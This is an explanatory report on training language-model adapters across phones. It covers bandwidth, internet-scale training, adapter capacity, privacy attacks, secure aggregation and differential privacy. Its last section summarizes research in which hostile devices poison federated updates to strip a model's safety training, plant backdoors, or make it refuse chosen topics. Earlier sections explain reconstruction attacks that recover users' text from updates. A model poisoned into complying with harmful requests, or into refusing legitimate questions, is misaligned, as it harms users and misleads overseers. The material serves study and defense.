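| 60 megabits per second | 0.5 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 31 seconds | 13 hours |

A phone on a typical connection would spend longer uploading a full model than training it, but uploading an adapter takes less than a thousandth of a ten-minute session.

The coordinator's traffic is modest too. It receives 25 GB from 6,500 phones in each round, an average of about 330 megabits per second. Over 3,000 rounds it receives 75 TB and sends out about as much. Phones that don't already have the base model would need to download it once, about 1.7 GB at 4 bits per weight.

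*EcoLoRA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the upload further by combining three techniques. It divides the adapter into segments, and each device uploads only one per round, in rotation, so that the cohort still covers all of them. The device sends only the largest values in its segment and saves the rest to add to later uploads. It also encodes the position of each value it sends as the distance from the previous one. If it sends a tenth of the values, each position takes 4.8 bits on average instead of 16.

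With these techniques, devices training only the B matrices of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model uploaded 89% less. Total traffic fell by only 58% because downloads shrank less. Accuracy on science questions did not change. In a simulated network with upload speeds of 1 megabit per second and download speeds of 5, the techniques cut communication time by up to 79% and total training time by up to 65%.

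Dividing the adapter into segments saved the most upload time. But with ten segments instead of five, training no longer reached the target accuracy, probably because each segment then came from only one of the ten devices in a round.

The technique would matter less for the fleet described here. On a typical home connection it would save under half a second per round. On a 1-megabit connection it might save 27 seconds out of ten minutes, which would help where data is expensive. It also relies on devices that return often. Liu and colleagues simulated 100 devices, with 10 in each of 40 rounds, so a device took part about every tenth round. A phone that contributes two or three times in a month would hold its unsent values for weeks, and by then they would be corrections to a much older model.

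### Training over the internet on stronger machines

Several companies train whole models over the internet, using stronger hardware than phones. Many of them rely on DiLoCo, a method published in 2023 that closely resembles federated averaging. Each node, which may be one computer or a whole cluster, holds a copy of the model and trains it for many steps before sharing the result. If θ is the shared model and θₘ is node m's copy after local training, the average change across M nodes is:

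Δ = (1/M) Σₘ (θ − θₘ)

DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Without momentum, and with a step size of 1, the method reduces to plain averaging. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), momentum makes the model much better.

Nodes can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. But performance falls as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis cites experiments in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to perform as well.

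The same rule gives a factor of 5.5 for 6,500 phones, which would reduce their 17 H100s to about three. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used eight nodes and trained whole models rather than adapters. The true factor for a phone fleet could be much smaller or larger.

*Covenant-72B*, from March 2026, describes the largest such run its developers knew of. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and every participant had at least eight data-center chips.

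Participants compressed their updates by sending only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, or 146 times fewer. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Each exchange had taken more than eight minutes in INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model one-seventh the size.

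Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, though it did better on several other tests. Covenant-72B therefore matched a model from 2023, about three years old.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A million iPhones would need 16 nights to do that much arithmetic, although no phone could hold the model.

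Google's researchers have since worked on how to handle machines that fail or fall behind. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips keeps training while it sends parts of its model to a central server. The server waits only for a minimum number of groups, then briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 13 seconds. When all the chips trained as a single group, they did useful work only 40% of the time, even though training could continue on the healthy ones. Splitting them into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%.

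A system coordinating phones could also avoid waiting for slow devices, as Meta's Papaya already does. But Decoupled DiLoCo assumes much better connections than phones have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are at least 33 times as fast as a typical home upload.

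### How far internet training might grow

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the most advanced models. In December 2025, the internet runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as those models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

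Epoch AI doubted that the trend would last that long, because the projects would run out of participants. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Running at that speed for 100 days would provide 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as developers used to train GPT-4 and other models of its generation. The Bitcoin network, with about $30 billion of hardware, suggests that a network could grow larger than Folding@home did. From these two examples, Epoch AI concluded that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but would probably not reach the scale of frontier training runs this decade.

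Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth in compute per year, no faster than in frontier training, although two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

A million iPhones would deliver about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is slightly more than the network that trained Covenant-72B, the largest active network Epoch AI found, and about two-fifths of Folding@home's peak. The disadvantage is that each phone supplies only a small part of that speed, yet has to hold a complete copy of the model.

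### Phones that only run the model

A phone can also contribute to training by running only inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Phones can generate the answers, since that step is inference, and only the machines that update the weights need training hardware.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) improved a 32-billion-parameter model by dividing the work between volunteers' machines, which generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster, which did the training. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating nodes.

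For each step, the volunteers' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems. Trusted machines checked that the answers came from the right model, and the cluster used the accepted answers to update the weights eight times. Relay servers then took an average of 14 minutes to send the new weights (62 GB) to the volunteers.

To avoid idle time, volunteers' machines kept generating answers with an older version of the model while waiting for the new one. The cluster trained on answers at least two steps old. In a preliminary test with a smaller model, answers up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones.

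Writing answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so more than 80% of the arithmetic ran on the volunteers' machines. One reason is that the cluster discarded any problem whose 16 answers all received the same score, since identical scores don't show which answers were better. The volunteers' machines then had to write more answers as replacements.

The final model was only slightly better than the original. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 66.1% to 67.8% on programming, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the original model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement.

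This arrangement would suit phones in some ways, since their software already handles inference well. If the cluster trained only an adapter, phones that had the base model would download a few megabytes per step instead of the full weights.

Phones would still be slow at writing long answers, because a device has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token, and phones have much less memory bandwidth than data-center chips. INTELLECT-2's checks would also reject answers from a phone that stored the model at 4 bits, unless the checking machines used the same compressed version.

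Privacy would depend on which problems the phones worked on. Answers to public mathematics questions reveal nothing about a phone's owner, but answers based on the owner's messages might, and the cluster would have to read those answers to learn from them. Prime Intellect, which developed INTELLECT-2, trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

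## What could pooled updates change in a model?

A pooled adapter could probably change how a small model writes and make it better at a narrow task, such as sorting news stories by topic. It could also add some new facts, though far fewer than the phones contain. Improving the model across many kinds of problem is much harder, because that takes more varied data than phones hold and more capacity than a small adapter has.

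### Narrow tasks and personal preferences

Geyko and colleagues tested personalization on seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark in which a model uses a person's past records to predict something about a new record. In four tasks the model picks an answer from a fixed set, for example the tag a person would give a movie. In the other three it writes a headline, a title or a tweet, and the score measures how many words match what the person wrote.

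They first compared two ways of helping SmolLM3-3B. Retrieval puts the person's four most similar records into the prompt and leaves the weights alone. The many-user adapter learned a task from the records of many people. Between 870 and 2,500 other people served as test cases for each task:

| Task | Base model | Retrieval | Many-user adapter | Adapter and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | 0.136 | 0.278 | 0.468 | 0.547 |
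| News categorization | 0.256 | 0.542 | 0.646 | 0.741 |
| Rating prediction | 0.437 | 0.648 | 0.712 | 0.784 |
| Citation identification | 0.500 | 0.549 | 0.536 | 0.716 |
| News headline | 0.136 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.211 |
| Scholarly title | 0.331 | 0.336 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| Tweet paraphrase | 0.395 | 0.414 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

The adapter alone beat retrieval on six of the seven tasks. On movie tagging, accuracy was 46.8% with the adapter and 27.8% with retrieval. Some of this gain may come from learning which answers the benchmark accepts, since the base model got only 14% of the movie tags right. The adapter did not beat retrieval on citation identification, where the model guesses which of two papers a person cited. The answer depends on the person's earlier work, so the adapter did little better than chance until retrieval supplied that work.

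Geyko and colleagues then added a per-user adapter for people with long histories, about 100 on most tasks. These tests used a different prompt and only one retrieved record, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table. Scores rose from 0.361 to 0.488 for movie tagging, but only from 0.805 to 0.811 for news categorization and from 0.158 to 0.159 for headline writing. They fell slightly for tweets and scholarly titles. Word overlap is a crude measure of style, so the adapters may have picked up habits that the scores don't measure.

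A few heavy users account for most of the improvement in movie tagging. The gain was 12.7 points across all predictions but only 3.0 when each person counted equally. Training on the iPhone gave almost the same results (12.0 and 2.7 points). The eight people with 100 or more records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. An adapter trained on somebody else's history added only 1.2 points across all predictions, so most of the improvement was specific to the person.

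The many-user adapter is the part a federated system could try to produce, although Geyko and colleagues trained it on a server. Averaging per-user adapters would remove much of what made them personal. Pooling would therefore mostly train every phone's model to do the task, which helps people whose own histories are too short to learn from.

*EdgeFlowerTune* gives some idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained across phones instead of centrally. Its test devices trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. *EdgeFlowerTune* reports accuracy of 63.2% before training, 72.0% when each device trained alone, 77.7% with federated averaging and 80.2% with all the data in one place. Federated averaging achieved about 85% of the gain from central training, and training alone achieved about half. Data on real phones would be less tidy than these public questions,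 which were labelled and divided into roughly equal shares.

### Learning without right answers

Unlike most messages, notes and photos on a phone, LaMP records also come with right answers, such as a rating someone gave or a headline someone wrote. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) points out that methods for teaching models to follow instructions usually assume ready-made pairs of instructions and responses, while the data on users' devices is mostly unstructured text.

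Predicting the next word avoids this problem, because the word a person types next is the right answer. That is one reason keyboards suit federated learning well. But training on next-word prediction teaches a model to write like its users, whose messages contain many greetings and everyday plans but few worked solutions to hard problems. Much of the rest concerns one person's life and would not help anyone else's model.

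Some federated systems use the model to turn unstructured text into training examples in the form of questions and answers. *Federated Large Language Models* notes that one such system, FedIT-U2S, lacks a good way to screen these examples and depends heavily on the quality of the base model. On a phone, the same small model might have to write the examples and then learn from them.

Conversations with a chatbot are more useful, because people often object to a bad reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned these objections into a training signal. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's reply and o the person's next message. For each token yᵢ in the reply, the method compares two probabilities:

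Aᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)]

The denominator is the probability the model ordinarily gives the token. The numerator is the probability it gives the same token when the person's next message is added to its input. Suppose a person asks for a one-word answer, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.20 to 0.05, Aᵢ is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in future replies without anyone having to label the reply as good or bad.

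Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages, which changed how the models replied much more than what they knew. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.3% to 51.9% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions rose slightly, from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on a difficult knowledge test barely moved, from 62.5% to 63.3%. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

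*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which also trained on real conversations, reports gains in reasoning as well as other tasks, so the signal may affect more than style. A follow-up message still shows only what the person wanted, which is not always correct. Pooling updates into one adapter would also partly cancel out conflicting preferences, such as those for shorter and longer replies, so the shared model would learn the preferences that most of its users have in common.

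### When a small adapter is enough

Adapters can match full fine-tuning on the smaller datasets typical of fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each configuration. Adapters of every rank at first learned at about the same pace as full fine-tuning, but low-rank adapters fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

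To match full fine-tuning, an adapter needs both enough capacity and the right placement. Besides its attention matrices, a language model has feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that an attention-only adapter with 250 million trained values did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million. Geyko and colleagues placed their adapters only in attention matrices, so a different placement might have improved their personalization results, though it would also have lengthened training on the phone.

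Adapters fall short when there is a lot of varied material to learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison by Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. At ranks 16 and 64, adapters trailed full fine-tuning. At rank 256, they matched it when trained on instructions and answers, but not in continued pretraining on large amounts of text. The changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

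*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) reports that LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning when data is mixed or new material keeps arriving. A phone fleet would have both conditions. The paper also reports that high-rank adapters often leave much of their rank unused, so a larger adapter would not necessarily solve the problem.

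Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings, and that raising the rank did not help. A federated cohort of thousands of phones might have the same problem.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, very small adapters can be enough. When Thinking Machines Lab trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, adapters of rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. This may be because a right-or-wrong score supplies little information, whereas a worked solution supplies some with every token. If each score supplies at most one bit, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million trained values, more than enough to store them.

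In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen2.5 model with about seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

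A 26-byte update is too small to hold the knowledge needed for arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had this knowledge and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

In other experiments, adapters did worse than full fine-tuning. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 40.5% on mathematics tests. The average rose to 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA and 44.9% with full fine-tuning, while rank-1 adapters did poorly. Part of the gap may be due to using the same learning rate for every method, since Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at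 about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), rank-64 adapters for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters trailed full fine-tuning by 1.8 to 3.7 points.

The choice of base model can matter more than the adapter's size. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports results from training on very hard mathematics problems. Qwen3 8B scored 79% with a rank-1 adapter but only 5% at rank 128, where training collapsed. The best LoRA run with Llama 3.1 8B reached 2.7%. The paper attributes the collapse at high rank to a combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule, since Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse. Llama may have scored low because it almost never found a correct answer and so earned almost no rewards to learn from.

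Rewards are hard to compute on a phone fleet because no program can check whether a message to a friend was a good one. A program can check answers to mathematics problems, but sending those problems to the phones would leave the owners' data unused.

### How many new facts fit

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which amounts to 704 bits. Earlier training can't help a model predict random tokens, so any improvement must come from memory. On a very small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained value, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning. Capacity also depended on placement. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters of similar size stored 2.27 bits per value in the feed-forward matrices and 0.53 in the attention matrices.

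The adapter that the iPhone trained for SmolLM3-3B has 1.9 million values, all in attention matrices. It could store about 480 KB at 2 bits per value, or about 127 KB at 0.53 bits. These figures are rough because Tan and colleagues tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters, and their measurements were still rising when training ended. But 8.5 million phones contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model, and even 480 KB divided among that many phones is less than half a bit each.

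A pooled adapter could learn facts that appear in many people's messages, such as the name of a new product, but it is too small to store the private details of millions of people. Noise added for privacy would also tend to hide facts found on only a few phones.

Within these limits, adapters can learn facts reliably. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), a single adapter given up to 500 facts that were new to the model learned all of them, although the model forgot some things it had known. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on fictional phone books and on false statements that contradicted what the model knew. Adapters with a higher rank could store more before their accuracy dropped.

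The form of the training text also makes a large difference. When Back and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B the contents of recent research papers, its answers got an average score of 3.2 from a grading model after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on questions and answers about that text. GPT-4.1 wrote those questions and answers, and ones written by Llama 3.1 8B worked less well. A phone would probably have to write them with an even smaller model.

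Several small adapters can hold more information than a single large one. Back and colleagues divided a 64,000-token phone book among small adapters with the same total number of trained values as one large adapter. The small adapters did better, as long as the system always loaded the right one. In a test on research papers, where a standard text search chose the adapter, the results could be worse than with a single adapter. A fleet could train a different adapter for each subject, but the system would then have the same difficulty choosing the right one.

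Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts that a model cannot guess. Tan and colleagues hid random codes in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never produced the right code and so was almost never rewarded.

A company has little reason to use phones to teach a model public facts. It can train the model on news articles in a data center, where the text is cleaner and a large model can write the questions.

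### Broad capability and frontier models

Small models can become very good at one thing without improving at everything. *Floe* (Tian, Tam and colleagues, 2026) cites AceMath, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. It scored 63% on a set of competition problems, compared with 42% for Qwen2-72B, a general model ten times the size. On a test of general knowledge, AceMath scored 26% and Qwen2-72B scored 49%.

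Broad capability comes mainly from a model's original training. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the leading models have more than a trillion parameters and were trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers agree that LoRA falls short for this kind of training. None of the experiments described here gave a model broad new capability by training a small adapter on people's personal data.

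Small adapters tend to leave a model's existing abilities intact. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) trained a separate adapter on each document and found that LoRA preserved the base model's general abilities at every rank tested. But another kind of adapter, which adds new layers, lowered accuracy on word problems from about 92% to 60% at its largest size. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

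Most of these results come from models with one to eight billion parameters, and frontier models are more than a hundred times larger. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB, about 40 times the total memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, so an adapter trained on phones for a three-billion-parameter model cannot simply be added to a frontier model.

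Some findings may still carry over. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Morris and colleagues tested on mathematics, larger ones needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need to train only a handful of them for many tasks. The pattern is less regular for facts. Back and colleagues found clear gains between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and between 8 and 14 billion, but little in between.

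A phone could not hold a frontier model, so it could not compute an update to one, even if a few bytes were enough to change the model. Split training, in which the phone runs only part of the model, would leave most of the computation to a data center.

Phones could influence the output of a large model without changing its weights. In Floe, devices pool adapters for a small model that runs alongside a large model in the cloud. Both models score every possible next token, and each device combines the two sets of scores before choosing the token. This adds what the small model learned on the devices to the large model's general knowledge. Tian and colleagues designed Floe for closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot change, but it works only if the company running the large model releases that model's scores.

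## Can updates stay private while harmful ones are caught?

Updates can stay private while harmful ones are caught, but only up to a point. Cryptography can hide each phone's update from the coordinator, and noise can limit what the finished model reveals about any one person. Phones can also prove that a hidden update is within a size limit, which limits the damage a few faulty or hostile devices can do. An update of normal size that teaches the model harmful behavior is much harder to catch, because recognizing it requires examining the update itself.

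### Rebuilding text from an update

A coordinator can sometimes reconstruct a person's text almost word for word. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*. The largest was the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, and the attack on that model still worked when the device trained on 128 sentences at once.

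The attack is based on recovering a neuron's input from its gradients. A neuron multiplies its input x by its weights, adds a number called the bias, and passes on the sum if it is positive. Let δ be the gradient of the error with respect to that sum. The gradient for the weights is then δx and the gradient for the bias is δ, so dividing the first by the second gives x. If x is (0.2, −0.5) and δ is 3, the device sends (0.6, −1.5) and 3, and the server recovers x exactly.

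When the device trains on many words, each neuron yields a mixture of the lists of numbers that represent those words. The server can look up the list for every word piece in the public base model and test which lists fit the mixtures. It then arranges the matching pieces into candidate sentences, runs the sentences through the model, and checks the results against the gradients from a later adapter.

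The attack requires favorable conditions, including a server that can see one device's gradients separately from everyone else's. The adapters also differed from LoRA. They were small networks with biases, placed after the word representations and between layers. Chen and colleagues made them half as wide as the model, which for Qwen2.5-7B means 1,792 neurons. An adapter can reveal at most as many different word pieces as it has neurons, and narrower adapters leaked less. With GPT-2 Large, whose adapters had 640 neurons, the attack failed completely on two of three datasets once the device trained on 64 sentences at a time.

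In federated averaging, a phone also takes many training steps before it sends its update. The update therefore combines gradients from slightly different versions of the model, which should make the division less exact.

LoRA adapters are harder to attack, but they can leak too. An earlier attack worked on them only if the whole batch had no more tokens than the adapter's rank, so at most eight tokens at rank 8. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit by having the server alter the base model before the device downloads it. The altered model directs each token to a different column of the gradient for B, one of the adapter's two matrices. With rank-4 adapters in four layers, the attack recovered nearly all of a 16-token text. When the device trained on 64 texts at once, it still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

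The largest models tested had about 355 million parameters. The tampering makes the model useless for its real task, but a person whose phone trains overnight might not notice. However, the phone could compare the base model with a published fingerprint and reject it if it had been altered. A base model that everyone already uses would also be hard to replace without anyone noticing.

Compression that sends only the largest tenth of an update's values offers little protection and should not count as a privacy measure. When Chen and colleagues set the smallest 90% of gradient values to zero, their attack still succeeded about 60% to 65% of the time.

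### How the masks cancel

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the protocol that later systems build on.

Suppose three phones want to change one weight by +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04. In hundredths, their updates are 10, −2 and 4, and the server should learn only the sum, 12. The phones use arithmetic that wraps around at 100, so 109 becomes 9 and −17 becomes 83. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. One phone in the pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Here A and B share the mask 61, A and C share 38, and B and C share 83:

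| Phone | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +61 +38 | 109, which wraps to 9 |
| B | −2 | −61 +83 | 20 |
| C | 4 | −38 −83 | −117, which wraps to 83 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 112, which wraps to 12 |

Because the masks are random and the numbers wrap around, each upload is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the phone's update was. A real system uses a much larger range and a separate mask for every weight. Each pair of phones generates its masks from a short shared seed, so the phones never have to transmit the masks themselves.

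If C loses its connection, the server holds 9 + 20 = 29, which still includes the masks that A and B share with C. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes the usual remedy. Before uploading, each phone splits its seeds into pieces and gives them to the other phones, so that a large enough group can rebuild a missing phone's seeds. The server then regenerates C's masks, 38 and 83, and subtracts them from 29 to get −92, which wraps to 8, the correct sum for A and B.

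A dishonest server could abuse this by claiming that C had dropped out when its upload was late, then removing the masks and reading C's update. Each phone therefore also adds a private mask that it shares with no other phone. The other phones help the server remove either a phone's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

The reconstruction described by Chen and colleagues would recover little from the sum of thousands of phones' updates, because the phones' combined text would contain far more word pieces than the adapter has neurons. But a sum can still reveal an unusual word that only one person typed, so the system also needs to add noise.

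The phones can add that noise themselves. For Google's British English keyboard model, the noise in the sum of 6,500 updates had a standard deviation of 35, with a clipping limit of 5. The standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so each phone would need to add noise with a standard deviation of only 35 / √6,500, or about 0.43. That is far too little to protect a single update, but secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing individual updates. Daly and colleagues report that Google deployed this combination in its older system.

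Without secure aggregation, each update needs enough noise to hide its own contents. Chen and colleagues tested noise against their attack with a clipping limit of 1. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the attack recovered nearly everything. At 2.0, it recovered less than 2%, but that much noise made the model unusable. They describe the server adding the noise, so the server could still read the gradients first. Their figures are therefore best used as a guide to how much noise a phone would have to add before uploading.

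### Noise without random selection

If the coordinator picks phones at random and keeps its choices secret, an observer cannot tell whether a particular person took part in a round, so each round needs less noise to protect privacy. Google cannot pick phones at random, so it adopted DP-FTRL, which reduces the noise needed by coordinating it across rounds.

Ignoring step sizes, the shared model after any round equals the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far. If the coordinator adds noise in every round, the sum after seven rounds contains seven noise terms. The original form of DP-FTRL instead adds noise once to the total for each block of rounds. With eight rounds, the blocks are the eight single rounds, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the groups 1–4 and 5–8, and the whole run. The sum after round 7 combines the totals for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains only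 three noise terms.

The noise added to each block has to be larger, because each update now enters several blocks. An update from round 5, for example, enters four blocks, which cover round 5 alone, rounds 5–6, rounds 5–8 and the whole run. To hide that update, the noise in each block has to be √4, or two, times as large as if the update entered only one.

The method keeps the total noise lower in long runs. Over 2,047 rounds, adding fresh noise with standard deviation σ each round would give the running total noise of √2,047 × σ, or about 45σ. With block sizes that double from 1 to 1,024 rounds, an update enters at most 11 blocks, so each block needs noise of √11 × σ to give the same guarantee for a phone that contributes once. The final total combines 11 blocks, so its noise is √11 × √11 × σ, or 11σ.

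This proof holds however the coordinator picks the phones, as long as there is a limit on how often each phone contributes and a minimum gap between its contributions. These conditions matter because repeated contributions to the same blocks add up. Later versions replace the fixed blocks with a pattern of noise calculated for the training run. Google's new system can fit that pattern more closely to the run because it schedules all the uploads before training starts.

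### What the noise costs

Noise does more damage when there are more weights to train. The clipping limit C applies to the length of the whole update, however many weights it covers, while the coordinator adds noise to every weight separately. With noise multiplier z, n phones and d trained weights, the noise in the average has a typical length of zC√d / n. The average update can be no longer than C. Comparing the two gives:

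noise ÷ longest possible update ≈ z√d / n

For a noise multiplier of 7, as in Google's keyboard training, this comes to:

| What the phones train | Phones per round | Noise ÷ longest possible update |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter, 1.9 million weights | 500 | 19 |
| Rank-8 adapter, 1.9 million weights | 6,500 | 1.5 |
| Rank-8 adapter, 1.9 million weights | 65,000 | 0.15 |
| Full model, 3 billion weights | 6,500 | 59 |

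Training can still work when the ratio is above 1. Google's smaller keyboard models learned at a ratio of about 1.7, because useful changes build up over thousands of rounds while much of the noise cancels. The ratio is also crude, since a lot of the noise falls on combinations of weights that hardly affect the output. But it shows why an adapter suits private training much better than a full model, and how much a larger cohort helps.

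Experiments with privately trained adapters have been much smaller than this. Sun and colleagues used only three devices, each adding its own noise, which is close to the worst case. On the sentence-comparison task, FFA-LoRA still came within about eight percentage points of its accuracy in a similar test without noise. Thousands of devices could meet the same privacy budget with far less noise in their averaged update.

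More is known about training whole models privately. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and without noise. They used the results to estimate the best way to allocate a given amount of computing, assuming that each person contributes one text of 512 tokens.

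The best model size was much smaller with private training. At 10²² FLOP, it was around 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training calls for roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while private training with privacy budgets between 1 and 10 usually called for 1,000 to 100,000.

With data from 100 million people and a privacy budget of 1, extra computing stopped improving the results at about 10²⁰ FLOP, with a model of 114 million parameters. The 3,000-round run on iPhones considered earlier would use about 120 times as much. To train a billion-parameter model well, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people, accepting a privacy budget of about 10 and using about 10²³ FLOP. For private training from scratch, the number of people could therefore limit a fleet before its computing power does.

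Google has since trained a billion-parameter model this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, Gemma 40% and GPT-2 6%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39%, Gemma 61% and GPT-2 48%.

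Private fine-tuning should lose less accuracy than private training from scratch, because the base model learns from public text without noise and only the adapter has to be trained privately. McKenna and colleagues leave the scaling laws for fine-tuning to future work, so nobody can yet calculate how large an adapter a given fleet could usefully train with privacy.

### Faulty and hostile devices

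A device can damage the shared model by accident, for example if a software fault produces enormous values in its update. An attacker might try to make the model worse for everyone, or plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a particular word or pattern appears in the input. With a language model, an attacker can also try to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

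In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ye, Chai and colleagues tested how hostile devices affect the safety of a shared model, using Llama 2 7B. Ten simulated devices trained LoRA adapters over 100 rounds, with three devices taking part in each. Seven devices trained on ordinary conversations, and the other three trained on examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Another language model then judged the finished model's answers to a standard set of harmful requests. It rated 66% of the answers safe when there were no hostile devices, and 26% or 11% when there were three, depending on which harmful examples they used.

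The model's score for general helpfulness hardly changed, so a coordinator that tested only the quality of ordinary answers would have missed the attack.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found the same weakness in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The share of safe answers fell from 76% to 21% when a fifth of the devices were hostile, and to 8% when half were.

Attackers can also push a model in the opposite direction. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes hostile devices that teach a federated model to refuse questions about a chosen group or topic. The refusal rate rose with the share of hostile devices. This damage could be harder to notice because a refusal looks like caution.

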